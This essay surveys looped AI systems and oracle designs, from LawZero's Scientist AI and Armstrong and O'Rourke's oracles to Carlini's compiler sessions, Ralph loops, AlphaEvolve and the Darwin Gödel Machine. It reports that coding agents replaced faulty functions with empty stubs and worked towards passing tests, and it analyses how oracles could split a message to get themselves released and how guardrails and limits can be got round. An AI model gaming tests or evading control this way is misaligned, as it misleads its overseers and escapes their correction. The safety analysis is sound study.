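The team expects R_shell to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 risky turns of conversation with each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. The team offers this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors often share a cause. For example, a mistaken belief that a certain kind of flattery is harmless could produce all 10,000. R_shell is also hard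 to measure where it matters most, because random networks almost never predict well. A search that found many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

C_bad should be small because no training signal directly favours dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if being dangerous correlates with something it does reward, just as an irrelevant trait can spread in reinforcement learning by correlating with high scores.

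The argument also assumes that the Bayesian posterior is the training objective's only optimum, that nobody built the dataset to cause harm, and that the designers specified the right harmful event. It covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

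### Acceptable answers that add up

The guardrail checks each answer separately. It estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. If the limit is 0.01 and each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by just under that amount, every answer passes. But if the increases add up, the odds of harm grow by a factor of about 22,000, which raises a one-in-a-million chance to about 2 percent.

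This could happen even with a perfectly honest predictor, so the LawZero team has to assume separately that the total risk stays below the threshold. The team suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among a limited number of answers, which would be a cumulative limit, but leaves the details to future work.

A limit on the length of answers has the same weakness. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed a worst case in which an oracle is superintelligent, wants to escape, and has at least one possible answer that would get someone to release it. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no.

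Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together, the two oracles can send 1,024 messages, and nobody has judged these combined messages to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this arrangement if people can check the first half, and settle the first oracle's reward, before they run the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released. A single oracle that maximizes its total reward over several questions could produce the whole message by itself, so they also require that each oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer.

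The limit on each answer hardly restricts the total output if there are enough questions. Five bits are enough to pick a letter of the alphabet, so a thousand five-bit answers could spell out a text of more than 150 words.

### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give answers of any length. A random mechanism occasionally hides its answer from everyone, and an automated system later rewards the oracle according to how well the answer matches what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the oracle gets no reward. Influencing readers therefore can't increase its reward, and it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

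They tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company on course to make 6 made 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts remained wrong because it was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw the forecasts.

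Asking the question again can defeat this design. If the first oracle's answer is hidden and people put the same question to a second oracle and act on its answer, the first oracle has to predict a world that a forecast has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. But Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that operators will probably want an answer and ask again anyway, perhaps in different words. They add that if two companies each asked their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle would predict a world in which people had read the other's forecast.

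*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning, so operators never lose a real answer. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggest asking Scientist AI to assume its answer will be deleted when it estimates the probability of an event. This accounts for one predictor's influence, but not for the influence of other predictors whose answers people read.

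### From one training run to the next

Scientist AI's dataset stays fixed during a training run. If people observe the effects of Scientist AI's answers, LawZero allows these observations into the dataset of a later run as ordinary records. The training runs then form a slow loop, with the developers as the caller and the dataset as the carried state.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's fictional companies illustrate what such a loop could do. Suppose a company's profit equals 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of whatever profit a simple predictor forecasts. If the first predictor forecasts 6, the company makes 7.8. The developers train the next predictor on that figure, so it forecasts 7.8, and the profit rises to 8.88. The next rounds give 9.53 and 9.92, and the profit approaches 10.5, which is 75 percent above the first forecast. No training run rewards a predictor for raising profits, but repeated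 retraining raises them. The loop has no evaluator and settles at a fixed value, so it is not an open-ended optimizer.

Scientist AI should do better than this simple predictor because it learns to separately estimate the effect of its published answers. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting these estimates right is an open problem.

LawZero's bound applies to one predictor at a time. If each run has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, a hundred runs together have at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. But this holds only if the assumptions are true in every run, including the assumption about the dataset, which earlier predictors have helped to shape. The bound also doesn't rule out a series of predictors that each stay below the threshold but do serious harm together. LawZero leaves open whether its guarantees hold when several predictors interact.

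Selection between runs would be a bigger problem, as it would be for MONA. If a company redesigned its predictor after every release and kept the changes that led to more sales, it would be selecting predictors for the effects of their answers, even if every run satisfied consequence invariance.

Bengio and colleagues themselves propose a slow loop with an evaluator. Scientist AI suggests experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right. People carry out or simulate the experiments, add the results to the data, and repeat the process. There is always another experiment to do, so the loop is open-ended optimization, with information as the criterion. The researchers would use a guardrail to screen out dangerous experiments and exclude plans that tamper with the source of the information. People also have to start each round, which gives them a chance to stop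 the loop, though this only helps if they use it.

### Code that turns the predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues explain that Scientist AI could become an agent if someone were to "feed the AI's own outputs and new observations back into the next query". They want to avoid this, at least when the system is meant to stay non-agentic.

The program that does this could be as simple as the "master" program in Tallinn's example. It would query the predictor for which of several actions is most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, and write the result into the next question. Statelessness doesn't prevent this, because the question can carry the state, but it does mean that people can read everything that passes from one call to the next. Bengio and colleagues still worry that a hidden agent could work out its situation from clues in the question, so they advise leaving any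 mention of the AI out of it.

LawZero's 2026 argument does not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds. If the system needs to act, for instance by searching or using tools, LawZero would leave this to separate code that people can audit, with the guardrail as a further check. LawZero accepts that the whole system may then be an agent even if the predictor is not. An auditor could read the code to learn the loop's goal and when it stops, which nobody can reliably learn from a neural network's weights. But the auditor could not tell from the code alone what the loop will do, because that also depends on the predictor's answers and how the world responds.

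The guardrail also works only if withholding an answer is safe. That is a reasonable assumption for a system that only answers questions, but an agent, like the controller that runs out of calls, may need a cautious default action instead.

Bengio now hopes to build agents from the same predictor. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he discussed an extended design that he believes would keep the safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be that reliable in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a more modest role. When an agentic scaffold proposes to install a software patch, for example, the predictor predicts the likely consequences, and the surrounding system adds independent verification and operational controls.

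### Whether acting on an oracle's answers makes it an agent

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that Scientist AI is an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests or act on its advice in any way, which would make any useful oracle an agent.

Another participant replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about an outcome, even if people try to prevent it. If people change how they will respond, such an agent has to change its outputs to reach the same outcome. An oracle chooses its answers by whether they are true, so its answers stay the same however people use them.

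Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold, and will build it if the answer is yes. An agent that wants the bridge built answers yes. If the agent learns that the engineer distrusts it and will do the opposite of its advice, it answers no. An oracle gives the same answer in both cases. As the participant noted, this reply doesn't cover forecasts that make themselves true. In the example of the number that moves by 1, truth alone doesn't determine the answer.

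The same participant agreed that feeding results back to an oracle through a scaffold could in principle produce agency as dangerous as the kind that comes from long training on outcomes, but was much less worried about asking an oracle for a plan.

raymond d, who found the proposal promising, thought that it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. For instance, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone treats its outputs as moves. raymond d also suspected that people could easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident, even without a feedback loop, if its outputs affect the world in a consistent way.

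Part of this dispute is about what to call an agent. The chess program stays the same when someone plays its highest-rated moves, and it won't resist if that person stops or switches to the worst ones. Yet the person and the program together win games. If an oracle works as specified, people can stop or redirect the loop around it without the oracle resisting, which is an advantage over a powerful agent, but they have to notice that they have built a loop and want to stop it.

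One commenter described asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing that code. The oracle's answer is a single bounded text, but the code may contain a loop that takes in new observations from the robot's sensors. Nobody has to call the oracle again, so neither its lack of memory nor a limit on the number of questions would stop the robot.

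## Two thousand short coding sessions that built a C compiler

A coding agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. A user describes a task, and the model works on it, then stops and waits for a reply. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes an experiment in which a short script took the user's place, starting a new session whenever one ended. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions wrote a compiler for the programming language C that could build Linux.

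### A script in place of the user

The script is an endless loop. On each pass, it starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same file of instructions and waits for the session to end. The instructions tell the model to split the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose what to do next and carry on until the compiler is perfect. The instruction to carry on hardly mattered, because the script would start another session whatever the model did. In one session, though, the model accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed every running copy of the shell, including the one running the script.

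Claude Code normally asks the user's permission before it runs a risky command. The script turned these requests off, so the loop ran without a person both during and between sessions. To limit the damage a bad command could do, Carlini ran everything in containers, which are sealed-off environments on a computer, and gave the sessions no internet access.

A session is bounded more loosely than an eBPF program. No verifier has proved that it will end, and it contains its own loops, since the scaffold calls the model again for every token and after every command. It ends when the model reports that it has finished or asks a question. People had come to rely on these stops to stay involved, and a few lines of shell script were enough to bypass them.

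### Sessions that begin with no memory

Sixteen containers ran the script at the same time and shared one repository, a folder that also stores the history of every change. Each session started in a fresh container with no memory of earlier sessions. It copied the repository and read the notes there, which Carlini had instructed every session to keep up to date. Because the project was large, each session spent a good deal of its time working out the current state of the project. After finishing a task, it merged the changes other sessions had made in the meantime and sent its own back to the repository.

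To keep two sessions from doing the same work, Carlini had each one claim a task by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two sessions claimed the same task, the version-control software Git accepted only the first claim, and the other session had to choose a different task. A session stuck on a bug often left a list of failed attempts for its successors. No agent directed the others, and most sessions took the next most obvious problem.

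Despite the notes, sessions often wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, so Carlini assigned one agent to find and merge the duplicates. Other agents worked on documentation, the compiler's speed and the overall design.

Most of the state carried from one session to the next was the compiler. If the script had emptied the repository before each session, the two weeks would have produced 2,000 first attempts at a compiler, much as the toy loop kept returning 1 when it always received 0.

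### Ten dollars and fifty lines at a time

| | Whole project | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | nearly 2,000 | |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | 1 million |
| Output tokens | 140 million | 70,000 |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | about $10 |
| Lines in the finished compiler | 100,000 | 50 |

Each container ran about 125 sessions, or nine a day, so the average session took less than three hours. A typical session made a modest change to a few files.

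The sessions differed a lot, though. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, went through the project's history for a review, *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), and found that the first major set of changes already contained the basic architecture. Later sessions filled it in, repaired it and often rewrote it. The project used 1,400 output tokens for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps 10 or 15, so nearly all the output must have been something else, such as reasoning, commands, notes and code that later sessions replaced.

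A cap of 25 lines per session would probably have made the project slower and more expensive, but the loop could still have produced a compiler of the same size over more sessions. A total budget of $10,000 would have stopped the project about halfway.

### What gave the loop its direction

The script contains no measure of success. Carlini put most of his effort into supplying one, mainly tests that run the compiler on C code and check the result. He collected large public test suites and wrote scripts to build well-known programs. When he noticed a new kind of mistake, he added tests for it. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the model would solve the wrong problem.

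Carlini also had to fit the tests to the model. A long error report would fill the context window with useless text, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Left to itself, the model could spend hours running tests instead of fixing anything, so he added a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 percent of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, which let it tell whether a change had broken something. The samples differed between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

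Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded by adding automatic checks on every new set of changes and stricter rules against breaking working code. The coin-tossing loop worked similarly once its caller kept only the proposals that improved the score.

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could also divide the work by each picking a different test. But the Linux kernel is one huge program. When the agents tried to compile it, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so for a while they did no better than a single agent would have.

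Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler that already builds Linux correctly. A new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the problem was not in the selected files. If it failed, the agent moved some of them back to GCC and tried again. With one bad file among 1,000, and half the candidates eliminated each time, ten tries would be enough to find it. Because the agents tested different selections, they found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those required a further search.

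The loop therefore depended on GCC, a compiler people had already built, to check whether any particular file was at fault. Few projects have a finished version of the product to compare against. Carlini also kept improving the evaluator while the loop ran. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a reader's objection that an engineer had to keep redesigning tests and find a solution when all the agents got stuck. The objection is fair. Nobody intervened in the sessions, but Carlini ran a slower loop around them, watching for failures and changing what counted as success.

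### Where more sessions stopped helping

The finished compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passes 99 percent of the tests in most suites.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6's compiler did both. Carlini doesn't give session counts for the earlier models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that running more sessions can't make up for a model's lack of ability. If no session can find a certain kind of bug, adding more won't help unless one of them leaves behind something that makes the problem easier.

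Opus 4.6 reached a limit too. Linux on x86 processors starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, and no session shrank it enough, so the compiler hands this stage to GCC. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these flaws, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

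If each session fixes one fault and causes a new one half the time, 100 sessions remove about 50 faults overall. Repairs cause more new faults as the program grows and its parts depend more on one another. Once each repair causes one new fault on average, the loop stalls, and further sessions don't reduce the number of faults. Stricter checks keep out the new faults that tests can detect, but more sessions then end without contributing anything.

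Lattner was impressed overall and compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. But he saw nothing new in the design, and several choices suggested to him that the sessions had worked towards passing tests instead of finding general solutions. He concluded that the compiler would not do well far beyond its test suite, and thought the bugs users had reported confirmed this. His criticism fits how the loop worked, since only the tests distinguished good changes from bad ones.

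Lattner also observed that the model had clearly learned from the code of GCC and LLVM during training, and had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust, the language of the new compiler. Some critics dismissed the experiment for this reason, which Lattner called ridiculous because he had learned from GCC himself when he wrote a C compiler. Still, the model's prior knowledge limits what we can learn about loops from the experiment. Over many sessions, the model could assemble and debug a design it already knew, but nothing here indicates that it would have found one it didn't know.

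### From AutoGPT to Ralph loops

Developers had been putting language models in loops like this since 2023. That March, Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT. The user entered a role and up to five goals. The program then asked GPT-4 for the next command, such as a web search, carried it out and added the result to the next prompt. By default the user approved each command, but a continuous mode removed that step. AutoGPT became very popular within weeks, but it often repeated itself or lost track of its task. It had a caller and a memory, and its prompt asked the model to criticize its own work, but it usually had no outside test of its progress.

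The programmer Geoffrey Huntley shared a simpler and more successful version in July 2025, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. It is a single line of shell script that repeatedly sends the same file of instructions to a coding agent. Huntley named it after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but persistent character in *The Simpsons*, and used it to create a new programming language, as he describes in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*. Carlini's script is a Ralph loop with some additions.

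Huntley's main rule is that each session should do only one thing. The model starts by reading the specifications and a prioritized to-do list, then chooses the most important item. The model he used could hold about 170,000 tokens, and he found that its work got worse as it approached that limit. Starting a fresh session for each task avoids this problem. In this case, limiting each session to one task made the loop more capable, which is a concern for anyone relying on small steps to keep a system weak.

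Tests and other automatic checks reject bad code. Huntley also has each session write down why a test exists, because later sessions would not otherwise have that reasoning. If the test fails, a later session can use the note to judge whether to fix the code or delete an outdated test.

The loop also repeats mistakes in whatever it carries forward. Huntley noticed only after a month that his specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways, which wasted many sessions. Sometimes a search missed existing code and the model wrote it again. The model tended to write placeholders that compiled but did nothing useful, which he blamed on training that rewards code for compiling. He watched the to-do list closely, and often threw it away and had the loop write a new one. Some mornings he found that the program no longer compiled, and had to decide whether to repair it or go back to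 an earlier version.

Anthropic later turned the idea into a plugin for Claude Code. According to its *Ralph Loop* page, the plugin stops a session from ending and sends the original prompt again, leaving the changed files in place. Because the session stays open, the model can still see some of its earlier work in the context window, whereas Huntley's version starts each time with an empty one. Huntley doesn't consider the plugin a genuine version of the technique.

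The user can set the plugin to stop after a maximum number of rounds, or when the model outputs a phrase, such as "DONE", to signal that the task is complete. Like Karnofsky's threshold of intelligence, the second condition may never be met. It may also be met too early, since the model decides when to write the phrase.

### Larger projects in 2026

Shortly before Carlini's experiment, the software company Cursor ran a larger one. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that hundreds of agents worked together for weeks on a single project, writing over a million lines of code and using trillions of tokens. Their main project was a web browser. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post of the same title (2026), noted that a separate judge agent decided after every cycle whether the work was complete. The browser only partly worked, and one of Cursor's engineers told Fortune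 (2026) that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it yet.

By May, a loop had produced software that people use every day. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the translation of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Sumner did this in 11 days with about 50 looped workflows and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In each loop, one agent took a task from a list and wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another fixed it. After the first translation, the workflow divided a new list of about 16,000 compiler errors among 64 agents, and then moved on to failing tests.

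Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, written in a language that did not depend on Zig, so the loop had a good evaluator from the first day. But when told to get everything to compile, the agents at one point replaced faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner stopped this by giving the reviewing agents a stricter rule. He monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days, and when the loop produced bad code, he changed the loop instead of fixing the code by hand. Willison (2026) reports that the tokens would have cost an outside customer about $165,000. He adds that Claude Code has used the new version since June and that hardly anyone noticed the change.

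Lattner's complaint about working towards the tests is harder to make about Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a June 2026 benchmark that hides some of its tests. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. On one of the largest tasks, a single run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI thinks the same work would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. Models may remember some of these programs from training, but they also rebuilt several that they showed no sign of having memorized. Attempts on the public leaderboard now end after 10 billion tokens or seven days, which is about half as long as Carlini's loop ran.

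Cursor also used hidden tests when its agents rebuilt the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares the company's old scaffold with a new one, given the same models and the same amount of time. With the model Grok 4.5, the old scaffold's agents submitted 68,000 sets of changes in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace of the new one. Most of this work was wasted. The agents' changes conflicted with one another more than 70,000 times, including 7,771 times in a single file, and Cursor had to pause the run. The new scaffold's agents had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80 percent of the tests.

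The new scaffold changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. It used separate agents to plan the work and carry it out, a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, and shared documents where planners recorded their decisions. Agents also maintained a short guide for their successors, which the scaffold inserted at the start of every session. With one combination of models, both scaffolds eventually passed all the tests, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908, so counting calls or lines would have wrongly ranked the old scaffold as more productive.

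The largest run that its developers have described, by amount of code, seems to be a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from August 2026, though Cursor's browser may well have used more computation. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and mathematicians had expected that writing it out in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, would take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of code, using about six billion output tokens, some 43 times as many as the C compiler took.

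The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group that DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could see which statements still lacked a proof and choose one to work on. The platform also made checking faster and let agents search for earlier results, so the better record of the project's state may not explain all of the improvement.

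Lean could check whether a proof was valid, but not whether an intermediate statement was true or worth proving, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one agent approved a false statement on the last day, and another then found a counterexample by working through a specific case. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

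That line also gave the run a natural end. The last open statement was proved at 10 pm on 17 August, which completed the proof of the theorem. Only an independent recheck of the whole tree remained.

A web browser has no such endpoint. In early October the programmer Senko Rašić set Claude to build one from scratch, to see how a fully autonomous system behaves on a large project over time. Seven weeks later, Claude was still working on the browser, and Rašić used it to display the news of Anthropic's stock-market debut (Rašić, 2026, *AI is building me a web browser*).

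## AlphaEvolve and automated research, in which bounded proposals face repeated selection

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, keeps a large collection of competing programs, whereas the sessions that wrote the C compiler all changed one shared copy of the code. A language model proposes a change to one program in the collection, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and later proposals build mostly on programs that scored well. Each proposal is a short piece of text, and the model doesn't change during the run.

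Google DeepMind first used this method in 2023 in a system called FunSearch. FunSearch found better answers to the cap set problem, which is to fit as many points as possible into a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. It could change only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of outputs from small models. AlphaEvolve can change up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of outputs, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

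### One round of proposing and scoring

The user provides a complete starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that the model may change. The user also writes a function that runs the program and returns a score. For a problem about graphs, the program might build a graph, and the function would check that the graph has the required property and return its size as the score.

In each round, the software picks a program from its database to improve, plus a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user supplied. The model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement. The software applies the edits, runs the scoring function and stores the new program with its score, so that later prompts can include it.

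Two models write the proposals. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the faster Gemini Flash provides a wide range of ideas, while the more powerful Gemini Pro provides depth. A full evaluation of a new program may take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first to save time on bad programs.

The database keeps the best program so far, along with others that work in different ways. Further changes to the best program may not improve it, and a later round can then return to one of the others.

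The model's proposal is the step, the controlling software is the caller, the database holds the carried state, and the scoring function is the evaluator. There is nearly always another change to try, so in practice the run ends when the computing budget runs out.

### From matrix multiplication to Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Some earlier procedures use fewer than 49, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices, where the saving matters.

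AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication procedure by evolving a program that searches for such procedures. It started with a standard search program and reached the improved version through 15 mutations. A limit of ten successive edits would have prevented it from getting there this way, but a limit on the size of each edit would not have. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 matrix sizes.

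Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent and beat it in about 20 percent. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found room for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

For many of these problems, the evolved programs were steps in a second loop. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. Early programs were good at making large gains from a poor starting point and later ones at making fine adjustments, so no single program had to be good at both.

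Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. A rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Another program sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. A third result, a simpler circuit for an AI chip, is less significant because other design tools found the same simplification independently.

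*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still have to decide what to score, and this can take longer than the run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Carlini did similar work when he kept adding tests to the compiler project.

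### What happens without parts of the loop

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and compared the results at the same computing budget. The most informative test removed the carried state, so every prompt contained the original program instead of earlier successes, as in the toy loop when the caller supplies 0 every time. The model could still propose thousands of changes and the evaluator still scored them, but the results were much worse for both matrix multiplication and the touching spheres.

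Results also got worse when the prompts left out background on the problem. On matrix multiplication, the same happened when the researchers used only a small model, let the model edit only one part of the program, or stopped it from helping to write its own prompts. The small model's result suggests that selection can't fully make up for weak proposals, which agrees with the compiler experiment, where earlier models got less far. But FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models, so the benefit of a larger model may depend on how much information the prompt gives it.

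### How far selection can move a model's outputs

When a model writes *n* programs from the same prompt and the software keeps only the best, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this selection moves the outputs from what the model would normally write. It is the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, averaged over the selected outputs. The unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.7.

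Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this divergence is at most

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To derive the formula, let *u* be the share of the model's possible outputs that score lower than a given one. For a random output, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of *n* multiplies the likelihood of an output with share *u* by *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*, and ln *u* averages −1/*n* over the selected outputs.

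With *n* = 16, the limit is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues showed that the true value can be far lower than the formula gives, though researchers had often treated the formula as exact. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of one half, selection can at most double the chance of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely repeats an output, as with long programs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the limit to other kinds of output and other measures of distance.

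If each round starts from the previous winner, the limits add up because the factors multiply. Ten rounds with *n* = 16 can move the result by up to 18.4 nats, compared with a loop that passes on a random one of the 16 programs each time. If the model instead wrote all 160 outputs from the original prompt and the software kept the best, the limit would be only 4.1 nats. A single round would need about 250 million outputs to reach 18.4. This may largely explain why AlphaEvolve did so badly when every prompt contained the original program.

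Making each round less selective doesn't prevent this. With only two proposals per round, the limit is 0.19 nats per round, but 95 rounds bring the total to 18.4. AlphaEvolve's total is harder to calculate because its database keeps many programs and a prompt can combine several of them.

The number measures how strongly the loop selects, not how good the results are. Always keeping the longest of 16 programs would move the outputs as far as always keeping the fastest. The number is also an average, so it can hide large changes in the probability of rare outputs. A single round with *n* = 16 can make a particular output up to 16 times as likely, and ten rounds can multiply the chance of a particular result by up to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. If the score happens to favour something dangerous, the fact that the model rarely produces it is therefore little protection after many rounds. Quantilizers,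 which choose at random among the better options, directly limit how much more likely an output can become.

### Five-minute experiments without a set end

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a much simpler loop that improves the training of a small language model. The project has three files that matter (Karpathy, 2026). A coding agent may change anything in the training code, including the model's design, but it may not change the file that contains the evaluation. The third file holds instructions in ordinary English, which a person writes and revises.

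In each experiment, the agent changes the code and trains the model for exactly five minutes. It then measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it hasn't trained on. If the number has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the earlier code. That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. According to notes on the project, *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent's instructions are never to stop, so the number of five-minute experiments has no set limit.

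Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they made training a somewhat larger model 11 percent faster. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran the loop overnight on company data and reported a 19 percent gain after 37 experiments.

Nearly all of the 700 experiments failed to produce a lasting improvement, so much of the progress came from rejecting bad changes. The agent tested every change on the same text. If scores vary slightly from run to run, a change that makes no real difference will look like an improvement about half the time, so after hundreds of attempts, some of the kept changes may be there by luck. The gain on the larger model is better evidence of real improvement, since lucky results on the small model would be unlikely to carry over.

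The time limit also influences what the loop finds. Karpathy points out that it searches for the best model that five minutes of training on the user's own hardware can produce. Even if the loop runs for months, it scores each change after five minutes of training, so it would reject one that slows the first hour but produces a better model after a week.

Critics objected that companies had automated this kind of search years ago under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from its previous experiments and look things up on the internet. Kahn adds that the agent is improving a much smaller model rather than itself, so it is no more capable at the end of the two days than at the start.

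### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies selection to the software that makes the proposals. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Because such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

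The experiment began with a simple coding agent with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the software picked an agent from an archive, usually one with a high score and few descendants. The agent read the logs of its attempts at coding tasks, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The modified agent then attempted the tasks. If it could still edit code, it went into the archive, even if its score had fallen.

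After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model stayed the same, so the whole gain came from changes to the scaffold. For example, the best agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, and could make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

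The changes also helped models other than the one the loop started with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5 percent in the evolved one.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, which is some evidence that better agents were better at modifying themselves. In another version, each agent built only on the latest one, so a single bad change could hold back everything after it. The archive avoided this problem. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents, and Karpathy's rule of keeping only improvements would have discarded both.

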